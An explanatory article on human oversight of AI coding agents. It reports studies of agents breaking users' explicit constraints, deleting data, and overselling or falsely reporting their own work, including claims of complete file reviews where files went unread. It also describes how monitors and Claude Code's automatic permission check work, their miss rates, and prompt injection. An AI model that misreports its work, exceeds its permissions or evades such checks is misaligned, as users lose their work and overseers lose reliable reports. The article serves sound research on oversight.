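Experts also succeeded more often than novices. Anthropic counted a success as *verified* if there was hard evidence for it, such as passed tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate to expert users. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing a subject reasonably well, and mastery adds little. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, and the more knowledgeable users in 91% to 92%.

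The gap between experts and novices was wider when something went wrong. In sessions with a clear sign of trouble, such as a failed test, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without a result in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A likely reason is that people who know more can give more useful corrections. For example, if the totals in a shop's exported file are wrong, someone who knows that the shop records refunds as negative orders can point the agent to the cause, while a novice can only report that the totals look wrong.

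Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they are good at directing others, or because they are more likely to tell the agent that its work was fine, which counted as evidence of success.

These results are somewhat circular, because Claude judged both the user's knowledge and the outcome from the same conversation. When an agent makes a mistake that the user didn't cause and the user gets confused, the user looks less expert and the session also fails. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month, but this does not remove the problem. The difference between novices and other users is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

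### Turn length and task length

The autonomy study set its 45-minute turns beside a much larger number, METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours. METR calls this measure the *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half of the time. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as

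**P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)**

where *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* the time a person needs, *h* the time horizon, and *b* how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. With *b* set to 1 for illustration, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks.

The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That model was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working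 week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's figure of a week is the time a person would need, while a turn of 45 or 55 minutes is the time the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works five times as fast would finish a five-hour task in one hour, not far from the longest turns in Claude Code. A turn also ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user interrupts, and neither happens in METR's tests. Finally, METR's figure allows a 50% chance of failure, which a user with a real project may not accept.

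METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. The people who set the human times were new to the project, and METR's trial of experienced developers suggests that a long-standing developer would often be faster. The latest update includes some tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

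*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that plausible errors in the human task times could make an individual horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. The growth of the horizon is therefore more certain than any single value. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

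### Whether users could give agents more autonomy

Anthropic concluded from its study that models could handle more autonomy than users grant them, which it called a "deployment overhang". It gave three pieces of evidence. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so something other than capability seemed to limit their length. METR's time horizon was much longer than the longest turns. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

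This evidence is inconclusive. The longest turns may have grown steadily because users gradually came to trust the agent more, but changes in the product or in who uses it could also explain the growth. The comparison with METR's horizon mixes human working time with the agent's running time, and Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not try to reason across the two measures. The staff figures are the most relevant, but the models improved during those months, so staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. That would not mean they had supervised the older models too closely.

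Users have handed over more since then. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A model made these estimates, and they don't show whether the agent finished the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

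These researchers still had to step in often. Over roughly the first half of 2026, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures, published by OpenAI in November, showing that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. METR's tests suggest a time horizon of about a week for the best models of the same period.

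Naam (2026) quantifies this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the task horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The benchmark figures are extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, and real tasks may have unwritten requirements. But users have to work with such tasks, so a long horizon on clearly specified tasks is a poor guide to how much they can reduce supervision.

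OpenAI's intervention rate doesn't disprove the overhang either. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without help, and some users may have intervened because they changed their minds. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same model and similar tasks, randomly assign some people to leave the agent alone for longer, and compare the results and the time spent checking. None of the studies here did this.

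For now, the case for more autonomy is strongest for jobs whose results are easy to check, and it varies widely even within one company. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A researcher could sensibly leave an agent alone with a training run overnight but still read every line of inference code it writes.

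## What users correct: 20,574 coding sessions

A user who corrects an agent may have found a bug, a broken rule or a false claim that the work was finished, and these problems call for different kinds of supervision. In a study published in May 2026, Tang and colleagues sorted users' corrections by kind across 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Some developers had recorded their chats with the logging tool SpecStory and published them alongside their code, and others had contributed to SWE-chat. The agents ran either inside a code editor or through a command-line tool such as Claude Code.

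### Finding the episodes

Tang and colleagues counted *episodes*, which are breakdowns visible in the record because the developer pushed back. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did most of the analysis in three passes. It first read each session and picked out possible episodes, quoting evidence for each. It then discarded 46% of these after checking them against the quotations, which left 16,118. Finally, it labeled each episode by error type, cause, damage and outcome.

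Most of the candidates that the second pass removed were bad. In 36% of them, the model had flagged the agent for not doing something that it may have done in steps missing from the chat log. The researchers also tested the model's instructions without the list of reasons for rejecting a candidate. The share of candidates kept rose by 18 percentage points, but 27 of the 30 newly kept ones that the researchers read were false.

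People who checked samples of the results judged 93% of the episodes genuine and 82% of the labels correct. Two human annotators agreed well on who had resolved an episode (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on damage (0.71) and cause (0.65). Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the whole procedure on 500 sessions and found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, with similar proportions in each category. The shares of each kind of error are therefore more reliable than the explanations for them.

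Command-line sessions had about one episode for every 20 user messages, while SWE-chat's users pushed back after almost half of all turns. One episode can include several complaints, and SWE-chat's count also includes users who changed their requirements.

### Seven kinds of error

The shares below add up to more than 100% because 30% of the episodes have more than one label.

| Kind of error | Share of episodes | Example |
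|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38% | While setting up passwordless login, an agent replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed existing data, then prepared changes that would have done it again. |
| Misread intent | 27% | A developer asked for a page to be split into several. The agent made it load more items on scrolling, and the developer asked how to get to the next page. |
| Inaccurate report of its own work | 23% | Asked to re-verify a task item by item, an agent reported that all ten parts were complete. The feature then failed because a database column was missing. |
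| Faulty code | 18% | An agent wrote a test that expected the year 1961 where the program returns 1936. |
| Wrong diagnosis | 12% | An agent blamed a failed build on outdated settings and denied that the files named in the error messages existed. The next build failed on the same files. |
| Unrequested action | 10% | A developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the format, but the developer wanted every slide in landscape. |
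| Failed command | 3% | An agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's system did not accept. |

Most of these corrections have little to do with whether the agent can program. Faulty code is probably more common than its share of corrections suggests, because developers often repair it without comment. It also does more harm than most other kinds of problem, damaging the project in some way in a quarter of its episodes.

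In 28% of the episodes with an inaccurate report, the agent had also broken a constraint. Typically, it reported that it had met a condition when it had not. A user who trusts such a report has no reason to check the condition.

### Vague requests and ignored instructions

Tang and colleagues attributed 15% of the episodes to a vague or inconsistent request and 36% to an agent's failure to follow a clear one. In another 11%, the agent acted before it had gathered enough information, and in 9% it did more than the user had asked. In a few percent the agent forgot context, and in another few percent it followed common practice instead of the user's explicit rule. In 27% the log does not show the cause. Missing causes are most common for faulty code and inaccurate reports, where the cause often lies in files or program states that nobody pasted into the chat.

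Vague requests are easiest to clarify before the agent starts. If the agent asked to split up the page had first presented a plan to load more on scrolling, the developer could have asked for numbered pages instead. Acting too soon caused 41% of wrong diagnoses, so the user can ask for evidence before allowing a repair.

Better wording helps much less when the instructions were already clear. Suppose the owner of the web shop has told the agent never to touch the login page, and it does so anyway. Repeating the rule may help a little, but denying the agent permission to write to that file works even when it ignores the rule. Automatic tests can similarly enforce rules about how the program must behave.

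The division between vague and clear requests is less sharp than the percentages make it seem. The model was supposed to use the label for ignored instructions when no more specific cause fitted. Tang and colleagues' example of a broken constraint, the lost user accounts, carries this label, but they say the agent should have inferred the rule once the data loss was visible. Still, about 29% of the labels for ignored instructions would have to be moved to vague requests to make the two causes equally common.

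### Damage and visible repairs

In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, usually to the code. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent deleting uncommitted work while rewriting a project's history. That is about one in 1,900 sessions, so a developer who runs five sessions a day would see one roughly once a year. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half or twice that, and the count leaves out damage that nobody mentioned in the chat.

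Tang and colleagues report that 91.49% of visible resolutions needed explicit correction by the user, but a resolution is visible in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33% of the total. Episodes visibly resolved through explicit user correction therefore make up about 8.5% of all episodes. Where no resolution is visible, the conversation does not show whether anyone fixed the problem, perhaps often because users report failures more readily than they confirm that something now works. The 91.49% figure therefore does not establish that agents almost never repair their own mistakes.

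The method also makes a high figure almost inevitable, because an episode enters the data only if a developer pushed back. Bugs that an agent finds and fixes before the developer notices are not counted. Agents corrected themselves in 3% of the visible resolutions, and developers took over in 5.5%. For failed commands, which usually produce an immediate error message, agents corrected themselves in about a fifth of the visible resolutions.

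### Editors, command lines and change over time

Editor sessions had 13 episodes per 100 user messages, and command-line sessions had 5. Developers tend to work closely with an editor's agent, making many small requests with the code in view. They give command-line agents broader tasks and may see fewer of the errors, so the lower rate doesn't show that command-line agents are better.

Command-line episodes were also more likely than editor episodes to involve broken constraints (49% against 32%) and less likely to involve faulty code (8% against 23%). When command-line agents did damage, it more often extended beyond the code, for example to a live website. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the setting may not be the cause. However, the differences in broken constraints and faulty code remained, though smaller, when Tang and colleagues compared only sessions recorded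 with SpecStory.

Errors tend to recur. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. This may be partly because some projects are harder and some users complain more. But an agent that starts a new session without a record of the last correction can also repeat the mistake. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's correction into a rule and checks the agent's later actions and replies against it. Unlike a written reminder, the system can block an action that would break the rule, but it cannot undo one that has already happened.

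From February 2025 to April 2026, the overall rate fell by about 0.8 episodes per 100 user messages each month. Better agents are a likely reason. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, so that different agents faced the same goals. It found that the more successful agents needed far less correction. Another possible reason is that the later months of Tang and colleagues' data contain more command-line sessions, which have a lower rate per message.

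Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested actions fell. A problem's share can grow even when it occurs less often. For example, if episodes fall from 100 to 50 and inaccurate reports among them from 20 to 13, their share rises from 20% to 26%. The trend for broken constraints is solid, since it also appears in editor and command-line sessions separately. For inaccurate reports, the increase in their share is not statistically significant within either group, so some of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where such reports are more common.

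Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that works and tasks that look finished, both of which are easier to measure than honesty or obedience to a particular user's rules. This is plausible, but they cannot test it with their data.

### False reports that users accept

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared one report from each of 435 SWE-chat sessions with the record of what the agent did, whether or not the user had complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Tang and colleagues' data, which rely on users' complaints, contain about 3,600 episodes of inaccurate reporting, fewer than one for every five sessions. The samples differ, but users evidently don't object to many of these claims.

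An agent that makes a false claim has often done real work. In one session, an agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong copy of the project, a mistake that passing tests would not have revealed, and the pull request had not changed.

Yang and colleagues also followed 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong. Resolving the problem took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time (averages of 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes). These times exclude the time users spent reading and typing between the agent's replies, so the correction time *c* in the earlier rule would be longer.

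The research group Transluce measured something similar per session in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. An agent *oversells* its success if its messages alone would make a user think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supports, even though an accurate report would have been easy. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions and found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 sessions by Transluce's own staff. It rated 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively, as severe.

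Many of the ordinary cases are minor. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page behind the login. In a severe case, an agent asked its user sixteen planning questions through a broken tool, got sixteen empty answers, and saved a list of decisions the user had never made. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict before it was counted, so the 1.8% figure was checked more thoroughly than the 34.7% figure. Neither is a general rate for coding agents, given the sixfold gap between the two groups of users.

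Newer models still do this. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five jobs that required reading a set of files. The agents left at least one file completely unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents missed 58% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed completeness, compared with 32% in runs where they opened every file. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

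When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the models more often opened every file. But when they didn't, they still failed to disclose that the review was incomplete in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A person who directs several agents and reads only the final summary would not know which files the agents hadn't opened.

### Software that corrects the agent

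In February 2026, engineers at Meta described a program called Wink, which is meant to notice and correct these errors so that people don't have to. It runs alongside the company's coding agents, which keep working while it checks them. Every few steps, a language model reads what the agent has done so far and looks for three problems: drifting from the user's request, faulty reasoning such as repeating the same steps in a loop, and failed tool calls. Together, these occurred in about 30% of agent runs. When Wink finds one, it sends the agent a short correction. For example, after an agent had failed to run some tests, Wink's correction was to run a setup script first, and the tests then worked.

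Agents recovered in 91% of 5,194 runs with a single correction and in 79% of 5,360 runs with several. A language model judged the recoveries, and there was no comparison group, so the figures include agents that would have recovered without a correction. The engineers noticed that agents sometimes recovered on their own when a correction arrived late. In a separate randomized experiment, Wink detected a problem in 15.1% of its checks when it corrected the agent and in 18.6% when it only monitored the agent.

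Meta also ran a randomized trial of Wink in live use. Engineers using Wink stepped in 4.2% less often per session. The reduction adds up across a large company, but it is only about one intervention in 24.

One reason may be that Wink mostly repairs errors that users seldom complain about. Half of the runs with a single correction involved a failed tool call, while failed commands make up 3% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. A monitor can recognize a loop or an error message from the agent's record alone, but it may not be able to tell that a developer wanted numbered pages. Wink sometimes added to the user's work by causing an agent that had drifted from the request to stop and ask for guidance. Agents can also ignore a monitor, as they do users, which was the most common reason for failed recoveries, at 37%.

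Later systems also need to intervene repeatedly. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) tested a monitor called LivePlan, which turned 244 failed attempts into successes. About three quarters of those attempts took more than one correction, and the average was 3.7.

False reports may be easier for software to catch, because the evidence is usually in the agent's own record. FaithDetector, a checker built by Yang and colleagues, compares each claim in a report with that record. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. GPT-6 Astra, the model FaithDetector runs on, found 60% when asked to look for such claims without the checker. The user or the agent still has to fix the problems FaithDetector finds, and nobody has yet measured whether its warnings save developers time.

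## Approving each action: permission prompts and automatic approval

A permission prompt lets the user stop an action before it happens, whereas monitors such as Wink and FaithDetector mostly catch errors that the agent has already made. This matters most when the result can't be undone. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent in Claude Code's manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user sees the proposed command and can approve it, refuse it or tell the program not to ask again about similar ones.

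For the export button, the developer would get prompts for edits, test runs and new packages, most of which are easy to judge. But if the agent wanted to run a script that removes test orders from the database, the prompt would show only the command that starts it. The developer would have to open the script to see which orders it deletes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do.

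### What the approval rate shows about attention

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to *approval fatigue*, in which people who face constant requests stop reading them. The rate alone doesn't establish that, because a user who reads every prompt carefully would also approve 97% if 97 in 100 proposed actions were harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, but a plan offers more to disagree with than a command that runs a test.

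To measure how much attention users pay to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

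This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could also arise if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue cannot be the whole problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They may not have understood it, or may not have cared because the code was not theirs. People protecting their own live database would probably refuse more often.

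Real users describe similar habits. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Without an automatic check, people who avoid prompts would often have no check at all.

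### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second model judges actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview on March 24. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August and is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions.

The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without approval, because users can inspect and reverse such edits. Auto mode would therefore not stop the agent from writing an export that lets customers download each other's orders. Narrow rules set by the user, such as one allowing a particular test command, still apply. Most other actions, including other shell commands, web requests and the use of outside services, go to the second model. By default, it blocks many actions, including releasing to a live site, mass-deleting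 stored files and sending sensitive data to outside addresses.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's justifications nor hostile text on a web page could sway the decision. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass rechecks them.

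After a refusal, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The user can overrule many refusals, but has to be specific. In the web shop, the developer would have to name the orders to delete, since "you can delete orders" would not be enough. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

When several agents share the work, the check runs when the main agent hands over a task, while the subagent works, and when the subagent reports back. The check at the handover is necessary because a subagent receives the main agent's instructions as if a user had written them, so a task the user never wanted would look authorized.

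Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions but may not be worth it for some users, because a check for dangerous actions will not detect that the agent has misread the request and is building the wrong page.

### How often the check is wrong

In March, Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 actions from its own staff's sessions, and the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, about one in seven sessions of 40 actions would include at least one needless refusal. The agent usually retries after a refusal, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

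Missed dangers are more serious. Anthropic has published several rates, each for a different kind of action:

| Published | Actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,000 invented attempts to send private data elsewhere | 5.7% |
| August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
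| August 2026 | Attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the check | 7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work, but it is based on only nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

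The table's figures of 17% and 11% don't show an improvement, because clearly dangerous commands are easier to recognize than helpful ones that go too far. The August post also gives no new rate for harmless actions blocked, so it doesn't show whether a stricter check now blocks them more often.

The comparison with people is more convincing. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding a permission prompt to the automatic check therefore makes almost no difference when reviewers are this inattentive.

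Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more often for harmless reasons, the 2.4% makes auto mode look safer than it is.

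In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected in March that protection by an AI model is inherently unpredictable. He wanted agents to run by default in a *sandbox*, an environment with fixed limits on the files and network connections they can reach. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant human approval does not work, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worried most about *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page redirect the agent, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

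In a commissioned test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The test is little evidence of how well the permission checks work, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even with the checks switched off.

Anthropic concedes part of Willison's case. Its documentation states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and users can combine it with a sandbox. Its March post argued that a sandbox takes more upkeep, because users have to configure it for each new capability, and that network access breaks its isolation. A team that always works on the same project may find the upkeep worthwhile, since a sandbox's fixed limits hold even when the model misjudges what the user wanted.

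### Limits that the user never stated

In an independent test published in November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, each with defined limits on what the agent could change. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but does not mention that colleagues' files are off limits. Claude Code's permission check approved 13 of the 24 forbidden actions its agent attempted and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. The checks in OpenAI's Codex and in Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively.

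The tasks leave the limits vague on purpose, so these rates don't represent everyday use. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. More capable models did not solve this problem. These missing rules are the best argument for asking a person, because the user knows whose files are whose and the checking model lacks that information.

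But the user can also state the limits at the start. When the researchers added the limits to the requests and repeated the checks on the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%. (The starting figure differs from 13 in 24 because the model's decisions vary between runs.) The other two products missed between 20% and 26%, and all three blocked only 2% or 3% of permitted actions. The agents then repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, and none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code's share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

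This result is better than Tang and colleagues' data would suggest, since agents in that data often ignored clear instructions. One possible reason is that every task here was a fresh session with the limits stated in the request, while in a long session the user may have stated a rule hours earlier. The researchers also took the limits from the answer key. A real user has to think of them, and the developer of the web shop may not realize they need a rule about old orders until the agent proposes deleting some.

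### What developers say they do

Most of these tests used staged tasks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed 203 users of coding agents, in August and September 2026, about how they handle approval in their own work. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who were not, at 70% compared with 43%. That gap remained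 after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

Some actions are routine, so approving them without close review isn't always careless. The survey also had no question about which actions people had approved in advance through their settings.

Agents reduced the workload for 83% of respondents, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. Permission prompts don't help with the hardest parts of supervision, which were understanding code the respondents had not written, tracking changes across files and sessions, and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete.

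Developers were asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 who gave a usable answer, 66% wanted more reliable work, and 59% wanted agents' actions to be limited by set permissions, visible to the user, or easy to undo. One developer wanted it to be difficult for an agent "to create a large, silent failure".

The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the paid survey platform Prolific, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 251 for finishing in under 13 minutes, a cutoff they chose after seeing the distribution of completion times. All 251 came from the social media and referral group, none from Prolific. The Prolific group's main results pointed in the same direction, so the screening is less likely to have produced them. The sample does not represent developers in general, and people may describe themselves as more watchful than they are.

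### Approving every action or only the consequential ones

The case for approving every action depends on the reviewer staying attentive. An attentive reviewer can draw on information that isn't available to any automatic check, and Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Reviewing a prompt also takes a few seconds, far less time than rebuilding a lost database. But the experiment and the survey both suggest that few people stay that attentive. An agent that has to wait for approval also can't work overnight.

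Permission prompts are also meant to catch risky actions, but developers more often step in for other reasons. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

For most work, then, the better policy is to require approval of the plan, and again before any action that is hard to undo or affects other people. Some engineers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand on live infrastructure. Engineers at two other companies still require approval before the agent sends messages to other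 people. Anthropic picked these customers, so their accounts show that the policy is workable but not how common it is.

Fewer prompts may not be enough to make people read them. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before fatigue could set in, and none of these studies tested whether people catch more when prompts are rare. Showing what an action will change might help more. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though they may simply be more careful people.

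Developers also differ on which points are consequential. *Hedwig* reports a survey in which experienced users mostly wanted check-ins at milestones, and presents a coding agent that adjusts to each user. The user sets firm rules, which the program enforces regardless of the model's output, and the agent learns from past approvals and refusals when else to ask for approval.

The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks involving 11 changes. Hedwig missed fewer changes that needed approval but interrupted more often. For a simulated cautious developer, a language model judged that four changes needed approval. Hedwig asked about all four and about two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences in a file of written instructions, asked about only two and skipped two changes of a kind that the file told it to raise. For a simulated permissive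 developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. The test shows only that the idea can work, because it had one run per condition and no real users, and it gave Hedwig a head start in the form of simulated past decisions.

Learning from approvals could also lead an agent to check in least with users who have stopped reading its prompts, a weakness the test could not reveal. Hedwig infers that a user wants fewer check-ins when at least 90% of past decisions were approvals. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, a rate that would meet this threshold even if many of the approvals were reflexive.

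## Code review at 718 firms that adopted coding agents

Permission prompts and automatic checks stop dangerous actions, but somebody still has to decide whether the finished code is good enough to use. In a company, that person is often a colleague of the developer who delegated the work. The rule for when delegating saves time assumed that the same person saves the time *w* and spends the time *r* on checking. In code review, a reviewer who has saved no time spends part of *r*. Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard University, studied what happened to reviewers and to the amount of finished software after firms adopted AI.

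### How the study compares firms

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analyzing engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of the study covers about 300 million work events from 700,000 workers at 718 firms, between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes on GitHub, meetings, and items in Jira, a program for tracking work. A Jira *issue* is a single piece of work, such as the export button, and an *epic* is a whole project or feature. An issue counts as resolved once the code is live, so the researchers could compare the code people wrote with the work they finished.

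These firms did not adopt AI at random, so Chen and Stratton used *staggered difference-in-differences*. Suppose one firm adopts agents in June and a similar firm adopts them in December. By autumn, the first firm's monthly output of code has risen from 100 units to 135, and the second firm's from 100 to 105. The second firm's rise shows roughly how much the first firm's output would have grown without agents, so the method attributes the other 30 units to agents. The design is "staggered" because firms adopt at many times, which allows many such comparisons.

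The method assumes that, without AI, early adopters would have developed like firms that adopted late or never. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. But a firm that expects a busy year might rush these steps. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of GitHub Copilot and hiring, instead compares firms whose contract reviews came earlier or later, since those dates probably depend less on how much a firm wants the tool. Neither approach fully separates the effect of AI from that of other changes firms make at the same time, such as new rules for code review.

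Adoption is also measured here by firm. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business license for Copilot or Cursor. The results therefore average engineers who use AI all day with colleagues who never use it, and the effect on a heavy user is probably larger than the average.

### More code but little more finished work

Assistants had small effects, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects on all three measures of code.

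| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Resolved issues and epics | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work from agents, but not a smaller one, such as 8%.

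Chen and Stratton tested whether firms finished the same number of issues but took on bigger ones. They trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change. These predictions may miss cases where developers completed issues more thoroughly, for example with more tests. Jellyfish suggested greater thoroughness as one explanation in its summary of the paper's first version. It also suggested that firms were using AI mainly on low-priority work, or that it was too early to see results.

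Firms might also have used the time saved to employ fewer people. The study rules out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9% after firms adopted agents. The estimate for engineers is much less precise. It rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so these firms could have cut one engineer in ten without the study detecting it.

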